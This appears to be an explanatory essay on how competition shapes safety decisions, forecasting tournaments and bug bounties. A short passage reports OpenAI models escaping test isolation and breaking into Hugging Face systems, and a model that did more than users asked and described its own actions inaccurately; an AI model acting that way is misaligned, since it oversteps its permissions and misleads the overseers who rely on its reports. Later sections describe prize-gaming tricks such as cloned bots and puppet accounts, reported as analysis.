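OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) shows that rivals can affect a company's safety requirements. It sets out the safeguards that OpenAI's most capable models need, but if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed and to announce any adjustment. It also says that the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that its safeguards will remain more protective than the other developer's.

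Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The clause resembles the mechanism in the model because one developer's carelessness gives another a reason to relax. The conditions limit how far OpenAI could relax, but its own leadership makes the decision, overseen by a board committee. The Decoder noted that the new version came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews.

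In 2026, however, OpenAI slowed down, to its considerable disadvantage. During internal tests of hacking ability, its models had escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had "critical" hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The same framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements.

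In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. OpenAI said the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It also said it would revise the framework.

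In September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Tests showed that the model could do more than users had asked and describe its own actions inaccurately, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

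These decisions are good evidence that competition does not always override safety. They are weaker evidence against the model, because teams in it can take substantial precautions and still take fewer than they would without rivals. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell what it would have done with no competitors. The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra would also have annoyed customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. The training pause came after a serious incident, when the danger was unusually hard to ignore.

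OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that the usual version of this measure can't be compared between companies, because Anthropic's models split words into more pieces than OpenAI's and so get lower scores for the same ability.

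Armstrong and colleagues also suggested that teams could agree to take more precautions than they would choose alone. But with a shared measure of progress, each developer would know how close its rivals were, and in the model that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. The measure would therefore have to come with limits that developers follow.

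## Why would a forecaster in a tournament misstate a probability?

When a tournament gives its prize only to the highest scorer, a proper scoring rule does not guarantee honest forecasts. Entrants must consider which outcomes would put them ahead of everyone else, and the forecast most likely to win is often not the honest one.

### Two forecasters and one question

Witkowski and colleagues illustrate the problem with two forecasters and one event. Suppose they forecast whether outsiders will break a new model's safeguards within a month, and the better quadratic score wins. Anna believes the chance is 80%, and Ben reports 90%. If Anna reports 80%, Ben will be closer whenever the safeguards break, so she wins only if they hold, which she thinks is 20% likely. Reporting anything above 90% raises her estimated chance of winning to 80%, because she then wins whenever the safeguards break.

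If the forecaster believes the probability is 80%, reporting 95% would worsen her expected score by only (0.95 − 0.8)² = 0.0225, and it would quadruple her chance of winning. Reporting a probability closer to 0 or 1 than one's actual belief is called extremizing.

Ben can reason in the same way. If he expects Anna to report 95%, an honest 90% wins only if the safeguards hold, which he considers 10% likely, so he should go above 95%. Each has a reason to go higher than the other until both report 100%. If a coin toss settles ties, each then has an even chance of winning, and neither can gain by reporting a lower number. The sponsor receives two reports of certainty, even though both forecasters had doubts.

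Anna has less reason to exaggerate if Ben reports 60%. Her honest 80% then wins whenever the safeguards break, but so does any other report above 60%. She would do equally well by reporting 61% or 100%.

### A bonus on top of the score

Most forecasters probably care about their accuracy as well as their rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled two forecasters who care about both. Each receives a payment based on a proper score, plus a bonus, in money or just satisfaction, for doing better than the other. They found that such a forecaster should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one they believe.

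A simplified version shows how the exaggeration grows with the bonus. Suppose a perfect score pays S dollars, the bonus for winning is B dollars, and Anna has no idea what her rival will report, so every number from 0 to 1 seems equally likely to her, whatever happens. If the event occurs, the higher report wins, so a report of y wins with probability y. If it doesn't occur, the lower report wins, and her chance is 1 − y. If she believes the event has probability p, her expected payment is highest when

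y = p + (B/2S)(2p − 1)

up to a maximum of 1. The table gives her best report when a perfect score pays $100.

| Bonus for winning | Report if she believes 60% | Report if she believes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 60% | 80% |
| $20 | 62% | 86% |
| $50 | 65% | 95% |
| $100 | 70% | 100% |
| $400 | 100% | 100% |

Exaggeration also makes forecasters seem overconfident even when their beliefs are well calibrated. With a $20 bonus, Anna reports 86% for events that happen 80% of the time. Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that a decision maker who allows for the exaggeration can still get well-calibrated probabilities. For example, a sponsor who knew the size of the bonus could reverse the formula and turn Anna's 86% back into 80%.

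To correct the reports, the sponsor would have to know how much each forecaster cares about winning, including for reputation and pride. No correction works once the bonus is large enough to push every report to the limit, as in the last row of the table, where the sponsor cannot tell a belief of 60% from a belief of 80%.

### Why a better scoring formula is not enough

No formula for choosing the winner can fully solve the problem in a deterministic contest, where the forecasts and the outcomes settle who wins and chance plays no further part. A contest is strictly incentive compatible if an honest report gives each forecaster a better chance of winning than any other report, whatever they believe about the events and their rivals. Witkowski and colleagues proved that no deterministic contest has this property.

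The proof is a counting argument. Take a contest with one yes-or-no question, and hold the rivals' reports fixed. Any probability Anna reports has one of four consequences: she always wins, she never wins, she wins only if the event happens, or she wins only if it doesn't. So among any five different probabilities, at least two must have the same consequence. If she believes one of those two, she can report the other without changing her chance of winning.

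Adding questions doesn't change this. With m questions there are 2^m possible combinations of outcomes, so there are 2^(2^m) sets of combinations in which Anna could win. That makes 16 sets for two questions and 256 for three. The number of sets grows quickly but is always finite, while the number of possible reports is infinite.

The theorem shows only that honesty cannot always be strictly better than every alternative, not that lying is ever better. It also applies a strict standard, under which honesty must be best whatever a forecaster believes about the others. Srinivasan and colleagues use a weaker standard, under which honesty need only be each forecaster's best choice when the others are honest too. They prove that, under fairly broad assumptions, a deterministic contest can meet this standard if the organiser scores forecasts against the true probabilities. They therefore attribute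 the bad incentives to noise in outcomes, since an event with a 20% chance either happens or doesn't. No organiser knows the true probabilities, so any practical remedy has to estimate them or, as Witkowski and colleagues propose, use a lottery.

### A crowd that knows the same thing

With more entrants, reports can become extreme even when all forecasters agree on the probability. In *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) analysed contests in which forecasters share the same belief and care only about winning.

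Suppose ten forecasters all know that an event has a 20% chance. In equilibrium, two of them report 100% and eight report 0%. The two win only if the event happens, so they share a 20% chance of winning, or 10% each. The other eight win only if it doesn't, so they share an 80% chance, which is also 10% each. Someone who switched from 0% to 100% would split the 20% three ways and do worse. A forecaster who truthfully reported 20% would never win, because somebody else would always be closer.

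The winner in this example is lucky, since all ten forecasters knew the same thing. Yet the average of their reports is 20%, the true probability. Frongillo and colleagues prove that as the number of forecasters grows, the share who bet on each outcome approaches the probability of that outcome.

In any equilibrium where forecasters don't randomise, the theorem guarantees extreme reports once the number of forecasters exceeds 1 divided by the probability of the least likely combination of outcomes. For the single question above, six forecasters are enough. With ten independent questions, each about an event with a 20% chance, the least likely combination has a probability of about one in ten million, so the theorem would need nearly ten million forecasters. It therefore describes a contest with many forecasters and one question better than a tournament with many questions.

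### Do more questions restore honesty?

Many tournaments ask dozens or hundreds of questions, which arguably makes misreporting pointless. If a forecaster is 10 percentage points off on every question, the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. MacKay calculated that such a forecaster has about a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions, but only 2% over 400.

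Aldous (2019) notes in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* that people who only want to win should not be truthful. Later authors quoted the paper's statement that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'" as an example of the common view, but in context Aldous was referring to a forecaster's expected score.

The argument fails if the questions don't separate the forecasters. Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which everyone reports 50% on every question except the last, where Anna believes 80% and her rivals' probabilities are slightly higher. Everyone scores the same on the earlier questions, so the last one decides the contest and Anna should report 100%, no matter how many questions came before it. But a forecaster who exaggerates on one question out of a hundred is still honest about the other 99.

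Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, found a case in which the best forecaster misreports on every question. The forecaster protects a lead by moving each forecast towards the rivals' forecasts, which the paper calls hedging.

In one example, each question is like the toss of a weighted coin whose likelier side has a 70% chance of coming up. One expert knows the probabilities, while the others know nothing and report 50%. If the expert reports 70%, the quadratic rule puts them ahead of the others when the likelier side comes up on more than 60% of the questions. Reporting 60% lowers that threshold to 55%. With 32 questions, reporting 60% instead of 70% raises the expert's chance of winning from 87% to 97%.

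If rivals report exactly 50%, the expert would do even better by reporting 51%, which wins 99% of the time. Monroe and colleagues use the halfway point because it is also safe if the rivals' reports differ slightly from 50%. They prove that, with enough questions, reporting the halfway point beats any nearly honest set of reports, and that this remains true as more questions are added. When the likelier side has a 90% chance, 32 questions are enough for the expert to prefer reporting 70%.

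This disproves the claim that forecasts must become honest as the number of questions grows, but the incentive to hedge can be very small. In the 90% case with 32 questions, the honest expert wins about 99.9% of the time, and hedging can add less than a tenth of a percentage point. An expert who cared even slightly about accuracy for its own sake would probably not hedge. Hedging is more tempting for a forecaster with a moderate lead and a limited number of questions left.

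MacKay misstated his own probabilities in 2010, in a World Cup tournament at the University of York's mathematics department. He was leading with a few games to go, so he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. They turned out to be almost the same as the bookmakers', which his closest rival had been using all along. Players who are behind have an incentive to submit bolder probabilities than they believe. The department later switched to a logarithmic rule, which gives a score of minus infinity to anyone who rules out what then happens. Some players still put all their probability on one outcome towards the end and finished with minus infinity. MacKay recommends collecting all the forecasts in advance, so that nobody can react to the standings. Anna would still have a reason to exaggerate, because hers exists before anything has happened.

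Monroe and colleagues also found that two forecasters will report roughly what they believe if both think they have a reasonable chance of winning, between about 20% and 80%, and neither can predict the other's reports or the outcomes very well. Any one question is then only a small part of a close contest. Each extra point on it raises the chance of winning by about the same amount, so the prize works almost like a payment in proportion to the score. The possible distortion on any question shrinks slowly as questions are added. By their formula, halving it takes about sixteen times as many questions.

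But if one of the two forecasters is slightly more skilled, enough questions will make that clear, and the conditions for honesty will no longer hold. Monroe and colleagues therefore expect roughly honest reports in tournaments of moderate length. They also expect the result to weaken quickly with more than two entrants, because each then has to beat the best of the others. They conjecture that even equally good forecasters in a group would report probabilities more extreme than they believe.

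### The best forecaster may still lose

Aldous showed that the contest may not identify the best forecaster even if everybody is honest, which weakens one reason a sponsor might have for accepting some distortion.

He simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. The contestants' typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points, and each forecast was too high or too low at random. In a contest between two people, someone with a typical error of 10 points beat someone with a typical error of 20 points 92% of the time. But in the full tournament, the winner was most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won.

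A less accurate forecaster can win because the best forecasters all give nearly the same answers and so get nearly the same score, as if they were a single contestant. The less accurate ones differ from each other, and with so many of them, a few will happen to err toward the actual outcomes. Suppose a tournament has 100 events, each with a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster reports 50% every time and gets exactly 75 points out of 100 under the quadratic rule. Someone who reports 30% or 70% at random averages 71, with a standard deviation of about 2. One such person has little chance of beating the perfect forecaster, but the luckiest of a large group could get 77.

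When Aldous made everyone less accurate, with errors from 15 to 45 points, the better forecasters were more likely to win, but they won less often than one might guess. So the paradox is strongest when the best forecasts are very close to the true probabilities. Aldous also lists reasons why the model may exaggerate the problem. One is that contestants' errors are independent in the model, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. If their forecasts vary less around the truth, fewer of them can win by luck.

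The margin of victory gives some idea of how much luck was involved. For two forecasters whose probabilities typically differ by 10 percentage points, MacKay suggests that a gap of more than 0.02 in average score over 100 questions is good evidence of a difference in skill. He won his own tournament by 0.002 and concluded that he was probably lucky.

Srinivasan and colleagues observe that if noisy forecasts can win by luck where accurate ones can't, a skilled forecaster may do better by misreporting probabilities to imitate a weaker one. Monroe and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that with enough questions the best forecaster will usually win even if people misreport.

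### Averaging the distorted forecasts

A sponsor may not care who wins or whether any individual is honest, as long as the group's average is accurate, and competition may improve that average. In *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2013) studied contests in which people estimate a quantity, such as the number of security incidents next year, and the closest estimate wins. They found that the average of the strategic estimates is more accurate than the average of honest ones.

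A forecaster can improve their chance of winning such a contest by giving a forecast that differs from the others. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a case in which the honest estimates cluster closely together but the outcome usually falls well outside the cluster. A forecaster who reports an estimate just beyond the others on one side can raise their chance of winning from 1/n, where n is the number of entrants, to almost 50%. In the model of Lichtendahl and colleagues, forecasters have both shared and private information, and they compete by giving more weight to the private information.

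Giving public information less weight makes each estimate worse but can make the average better. Suppose ten forecasters have all read the same public report, and each also has one private clue. The report and the clues each have a mean squared error of 1, and their errors are independent. An honest forecaster with no other information gives the report and the clue equal weight. The table shows what happens as all ten give the report less weight.

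| Weight on the public report | Mean squared error of one forecaster | Mean squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 25% | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| 9% | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Averaging cancels most of the errors in the private clues, but it can't cancel an error in the report because all ten forecasters repeat it. The average of honest forecasts therefore gives the report far too much weight. In a talk abstract published by DIMACS (2011), a research centre at Rutgers University, Lichtendahl concluded that winner-take-all contests could be an attractive alternative to prediction markets because they are easy to run and potentially very accurate.

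Witkowski and colleagues reply that a simple average is the wrong comparison, because better methods of combining forecasts consistently beat it in practice and can make use of honest reports. One such method, the extremized mean, averages the probabilities and then moves the result nearer to 0 or 1. In the example above, a sponsor who received honest estimates and had read the public report could work out the average of the private clues and give the report its proper 9% weight. The contest improves the average only by making a correction that the sponsor could have made more precisely afterwards.

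*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* also provides evidence that a simple average is easy to beat. In the experiment it describes, with more than 2,400 participants and 261 events, prediction market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of other participants' forecasts in both seasons. Those other participants were themselves ranked by score, so the result is better evidence about simple averages than about the value of honesty. A sponsor who does want forecasters to emphasise their private information can encourage this without a winner's prize. Peker (2022) proposes paying experts for the accuracy of the crowd's average instead of the accuracy of their own forecasts.

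The case for competition is also weaker for probabilities than for quantities. In the contest among ten forecasters who all knew that an event had a 20% chance, the average of their extreme reports was correct. But when Anna believed 80% and Ben believed 90%, they both reported 100%, so the average was 100% too. A sponsor who sees only the reports may not know whether their average is correct.

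## Are real tournaments distorted, and can forecasts of AI risk be trusted?

A forecaster can in theory gain by misstating a probability, but may not notice the opportunity or may care too much about accuracy to take it. Distortion is also hard to detect, because tournaments record what entrants report, not what they believe.

### A winner who explained his method

The clearest known case is Kaggle's 2017 college basketball contest, which the statistician Andrew Landgraf won against more than 440 competitors. Entrants gave a probability for every possible pairing of teams. Landgraf built one model of the games and another of what his rivals were likely to submit, then combined the two. In a Kaggle interview quoted by Witkowski and colleagues, he said, "I searched for the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize."

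Landgraf was therefore aiming for the top five rather than simply reporting his best estimate for each game. The interview doesn't show how far this moved his probabilities, or whether he would have won anyway. He knew that luck mattered, and before the 2018 contest, which paid only the top three, he put his chance of a prize at about 4%, according to *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, published by his employer, Battelle. A random entrant in a field of 440 would have had a chance of about 0.7%.

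Even a perfect forecaster would usually lose a contest like this. *Building an NCAA mens basketball predictive model and quantifying its success* (2014) simulated the 2014 contest, which had 433 entries, and found that someone who knew the true probability for every game would have won only about one time in eight. Arfa (2015), whose team came 79th out of 341 the next year, advised entrants to gamble more by adjusting a few games by hand. He said that most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had done so. Gambling would produce that pattern, but this is only one entrant's impression.

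No published study seems to have measured how much prize seekers extremize in a real probability tournament. The nearest research concerns financial analysts, who predict company earnings and gain from being more accurate than their peers. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2012) models reputation and bias as well as competition, so an analyst's bold forecast may result from reputational concerns or bias rather than a contest. Jin notes that rewarding analysts for relative accuracy could push their forecasts apart but could also restrain their habitual optimism, so accuracy could improve or worsen overall.

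### Faults in the platforms of 2021

In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) examined three websites where volunteers forecast world events: Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and Metaculus. They found several ways the rules rewarded something other than useful, honest forecasts.

One was paying only the top few forecasters. In their simulation, a forecaster who knew the true distribution for each of five questions competed against 30 others. Honest forecasts reached the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting one forecast raised that to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With about ten questions or more, distorting a single forecast helped much less.

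Some scores also rewarded people for avoiding hard questions. Suppose a forecaster's quadratic score averages 0.84. Any question with a true probability between 20% and 80% would lower that average in expectation, even if the forecaster knew the probability exactly. A forecaster protecting their average would therefore skip the uncertain questions, which may be the ones a sponsor most wants help with.

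A more serious fault concerned questions that could end early. Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell averaged a forecaster's errors over the time a question was actually open. Suppose a question runs for a year, and there is a 10% chance that the event happens at the two-week mark and no chance that it happens later. A forecaster reports y for the first two weeks and 0 afterwards. If the event happens, those two weeks are the question's whole life. Otherwise they are only 2/52 of it. The expected penalty is therefore

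0.1(1 − y)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × y²

which is lowest when y is 74%. The rule rewards someone who believes 10% for reporting 74%. For an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, and none after that, the best report would be about 88%. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a question about nuclear war, asked at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, could have had this fault.

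Sempere and Lawsen also found signs that the scoring rule affected behaviour. One of CSET-Foretell's top forecasters commented on a question about antitrust suits against technology companies that a "yes" would earn a lot of points soon, while a "no" would probably take five years, by which time he wouldn't care. On Good Judgment Open, forecasts of whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office started out too high, as the rule would encourage. Sempere and Lawsen doubted that people were doing this deliberately. Forecasters may have learned from their scores that high early forecasts earned more points.

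Competition also discouraged people from sharing information. Nine of Metaculus's top ten forecasters commented on between 0.7% and 21% of the questions they answered, and the tenth on 60%. One top-ten forecaster reported commenting less after "realizing that it's better for me not to share." The organisers of a $50,000 tournament on AI progress began requiring at least three comments from each participant.

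Social pressure may have limited the damage. In *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, an earlier version of the work, Sempere observed that users of Metaculus and Good Judgment Open frowned on people who pursued their own scores at others' expense. Cash prizes were still fairly new on Metaculus, and he warned that the culture might change.

### How Metaculus divides prizes now

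Metaculus introduced its current rule in March 2024. On each question, a forecaster gets a Peer score, which compares their logarithmic score with everyone else's:

Peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of the others' ln p)

Here p is the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The site averages this over the life of the question and adds up the results, giving some questions more weight than others. If a forecaster's total S is positive, they receive

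prize = prize pool × S² / (sum of all positive totals squared)

Anyone with a negative total gets nothing. In *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, Sylvain gives the example of a $1,000 pool and five forecasters. Three have totals of 1,200, 600 and 300, which earn them $762, $190 and $48, and the other two have negative totals.

The previous rule used an exponential instead of a square, and one person sometimes took more than 90% of the money. Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring* reports that when Metaculus applied both rules to past tournaments, the best forecaster's average share fell from 41% to 21% under the new rule, while the top ten's combined share rose from 61% to 73%. Metaculus rejected payment in direct proportion to the total because it would have given everyone a very small share.

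Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* calls the rule "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. That description is accurate for the leaders but less so for forecasters in the middle. Suppose everyone believes an event has a 50% chance, and one forecaster reports 75% while the rest report 50%. The forecaster gains about 41 points if the event happens and loses about 69 if it doesn't. With 1,200 points from other questions, the gamble lowers the forecaster's expected prize by about 2%. With only 50 points, it raises the expected prize by about 64%, because a win more than triples the prize and a loss can't reduce it below zero. The gamble raises the expected prize for anyone with between about −40 and 112 points from other questions, however many questions there are.

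Metaculus's new rules fix several of the faults found in 2021. If a question ends early, Metaculus scores the remaining time as zero. The two weeks in the example above then have the same weight whatever happens, so 10% becomes the best report. Skipping a question also earns zero, so forecasters gain by answering whenever they expect to beat the average of the others. Many Metaculus tournaments hide the crowd's forecast at first, which makes it harder to copy. But Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so a forecaster who shares a useful fact still raises rivals' scores and lowers their own. It is less clear whether Good Judgment Open has changed its rule.

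Metaculus tournaments also still have a cut-off. In those ending after 1 June 2025, Metaculus no longer pays prizes below $50 and gives that money to higher scorers. In the Metaculus Cup, which has a $5,000 pool, anyone whose share is under 1% therefore gets nothing.

Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) divided $10,000 based on the forecasts in place on 17 January, so nobody could gamble later in response to the rankings. *Trading tournament payouts*, from the prediction market site Manifold, acknowledges that traders take bigger risks when a tournament pays for profits but doesn't charge for losses. It proposes adjusting payouts for volatility and for how many markets a trader covered.

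### Contests between AI forecasters

Metaculus also runs tournaments for AI forecasting bots three times a year, each with a $50,000 prize pool and 300 to 500 questions. A programmer can run many versions of the same bot for little money, whereas a person has only one set of opinions.

Suppose 20 operators each enter one equally good bot, and the best score wins the whole prize. Each operator has a 5% chance of winning. If one of them enters ten versions whose errors are independent, that operator owns 10 of the 29 bots and has a 34% chance. Entering ten identical bots would add almost nothing to the operator's chance, so the operator has a reason to make them differ, even by adding random noise.

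Under Metaculus's formula, an operator could also win more by entering exact copies of a bot. If ten bots have equal positive totals, each gets 10% of the money. If one of them were entered five times instead of once, its operator would get 5/14 of the pool, or 36%. Sempere and Lawsen described another trick, in which someone makes bad forecasts from puppet accounts so that their real account looks better by comparison.

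Limiting each operator to one paid entry would prevent all this, provided the organiser can tell who owns each bot. There seems to be no published case of someone winning money this way. Even without cheating, bots from different operators may give similar forecasts because they use the same underlying model, which would make the winner depend more on luck. Asking hundreds of questions reduces that problem.

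### Forecasts that nobody can score in time

All these rules score a forecast against a known outcome. A forecast that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 can't be scored for decades, and if it comes true, no one will be alive to be paid. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of extinction is p, reports y, and gets a quadratic score only if humanity survives. The expected payment is (1 − p)(1 − y²), which is highest at y = 0 whatever the forecaster believes. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes the same problem for an adviser who estimates whether a firm will go bankrupt and expects no pay if it does.

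*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed paying people for predicting other people's forecasts instead. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups, and each person predicts the other group's median forecast. The organiser can pay them as soon as both groups have answered. If forecasters expect the other group to research the question carefully and report honestly, their best prediction is usually their own best estimate.

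But the groups could also agree on an answer that takes little work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they all give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If two of them give any one of these answers, the third gains nothing by giving a different one. This stops being true of the first two answers if everyone knows that at least one person will always do the work, and that careful research leads everyone to the same answer.

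Private information is a harder problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only about 0.5%, so the article is worth taking into account. But someone who has seen a company's confidential safety tests may be sure that nobody on the other team has seen them. Reciprocal scoring would then reward that person for ignoring the tests.

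In the main experiment, 1,284 people recruited online worked on ten forecasting tasks. One group earned money for predicting superforecasters' forecasts, another for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, and a third had no accuracy incentive. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. Lehmann points out that the participants predicted a separate team of superforecasters, so the experiment did not test two equal groups predicting each other. It also used questions with known answers, because the researchers needed to measure accuracy. After reviewing more than 25 methods for rewarding unverifiable reports, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend using them in policy.

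### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest application to AI risk was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast alone and then worked in teams. The organisers paid for persuasive written arguments as well as accuracy, so participants had a reason to share what they knew.

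For dates after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, says the reciprocal score depended on the predictions about others. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had called such scores a "silver standard", to be trusted only as far as they proved useful against real outcomes.

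The table gives median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Top fifth of AI experts by reciprocal score | 3% | 0.24% |

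The experts' median estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters'. People who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates, but that doesn't show the lower estimates are right. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other's forecasts, and many had spent years discussing forecasts together. The sample was also small, with only five people in the top fifth of AI experts.

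There is no evidence that prize seeking distorted these figures. Participants earned nothing directly for the long-range forecasts in the table, so they had little financial reason to exaggerate them or to work at making them accurate. The medians are probably sincere opinions, but they may still be inaccurate.

Other problems seem more important than gaming. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cited dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so the experts who finished may have been unusual. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An institute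 employee thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this, but nobody had tested them.

Few forecasters changed their minds, despite months of discussion and payments for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried others were. The paper suggests that people look harder for evidence that supports their views when they are less likely to be proved wrong.

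By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both groups underestimated AI progress. This is a reason to distrust forecasts from either group that assumed slow AI progress, but it doesn't settle which group is more accurate about extinction risk.

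### Asking the same people again

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains. Because the same people keep answering, researchers can see who changes their mind and when. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that this could help distinguish real changes of opinion from noise and identify the experts who respond best to new evidence. Many of the questions have answers that can be checked within a few years. The fourth survey, for example, asked about AI companies' valuations and hiring, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

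The panel has run into the difficulties of asking people about other people's opinions. In one early question, panelists estimated what share of the panel would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress. In the first version of its report, the Forecasting Research Institute treated these estimates as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. The two can be very different. Someone who is certain that 20% of the panel will choose "rapid progress" may think rapid progress has almost no chance of happening. Readers pointed out the mistake in comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected the report.

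## What happens when the first valid bug report takes the whole bounty?

A software team can usually find out within days whether a reported bug is real, while a sponsor who buys forecasts of extinction has to wait decades for an answer. But the team has to check every report, including the many that turn out to be wrong or trivial, and the people who send them in aren't charged for the checking.

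### The life of a bug report

One of the best-documented cases is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and games consoles. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in his blog post *The pressure* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that it has perhaps thirty billion installations.

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how Stenberg's team handles a report. The reporter submits it privately through HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programmes. Someone on the seven-person security team usually replies within an hour, and the team begins triage, which means checking whether the report is valid, new and serious. This can take from hours to several days. The team dismisses most reports and reclassifies some as ordinary bugs, which may annoy users but don't help an attacker. If a report describes a vulnerability, the team and the reporter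 agree on a severity (low, medium, high or critical) and start work on a patch.

When curl still had a bounty, it paid reporters roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one, according to *curl bug-bounty stats*, a post on Stenberg's blog. In a programme that pays only the first reporter, triage also includes checking whether a report duplicates an earlier one. Reporters can improve their chances of payment by reporting quickly or sending more reports, and they can raise the amount by exaggerating a flaw's severity.

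### When is a report worth sending?

Let p be the chance that a report earns the bounty, B the size of the bounty, and c the cost to the reporter of finding the flaw and writing it up. The reporter gains B − c with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p, so the average gain is

p(B − c) − (1 − p)c = pB − c

A report is worth sending if its chance of payment, p, is greater than its cost divided by the bounty, c/B. With a bounty of $1,000, a researcher who spends $200 worth of time on a report needs a chance of payment above 20%. Someone who has an AI tool produce the report for $1 needs a chance above only 0.1%.

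This condition leaves out the cost of triage, because the programme pays it. In a talk in Stockholm, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg quoted an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about nine cents per finding. Reviewing them at half an hour of an engineer's time each would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding.

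The table uses that $36 to show what happens at the break-even point, where reporters send in findings that are only just worth sending.

| Cost of a report to the reporter | Chance of payment needed for a $1,000 bounty | Reports per paid bounty | Triage cost per paid bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 20% | 5 | $180 |
| $20 | 2% | 50 | $1,800 |
| $1 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $36,000 |

In the last row, the programme spends 36 times as much on triage as on the bounty itself.

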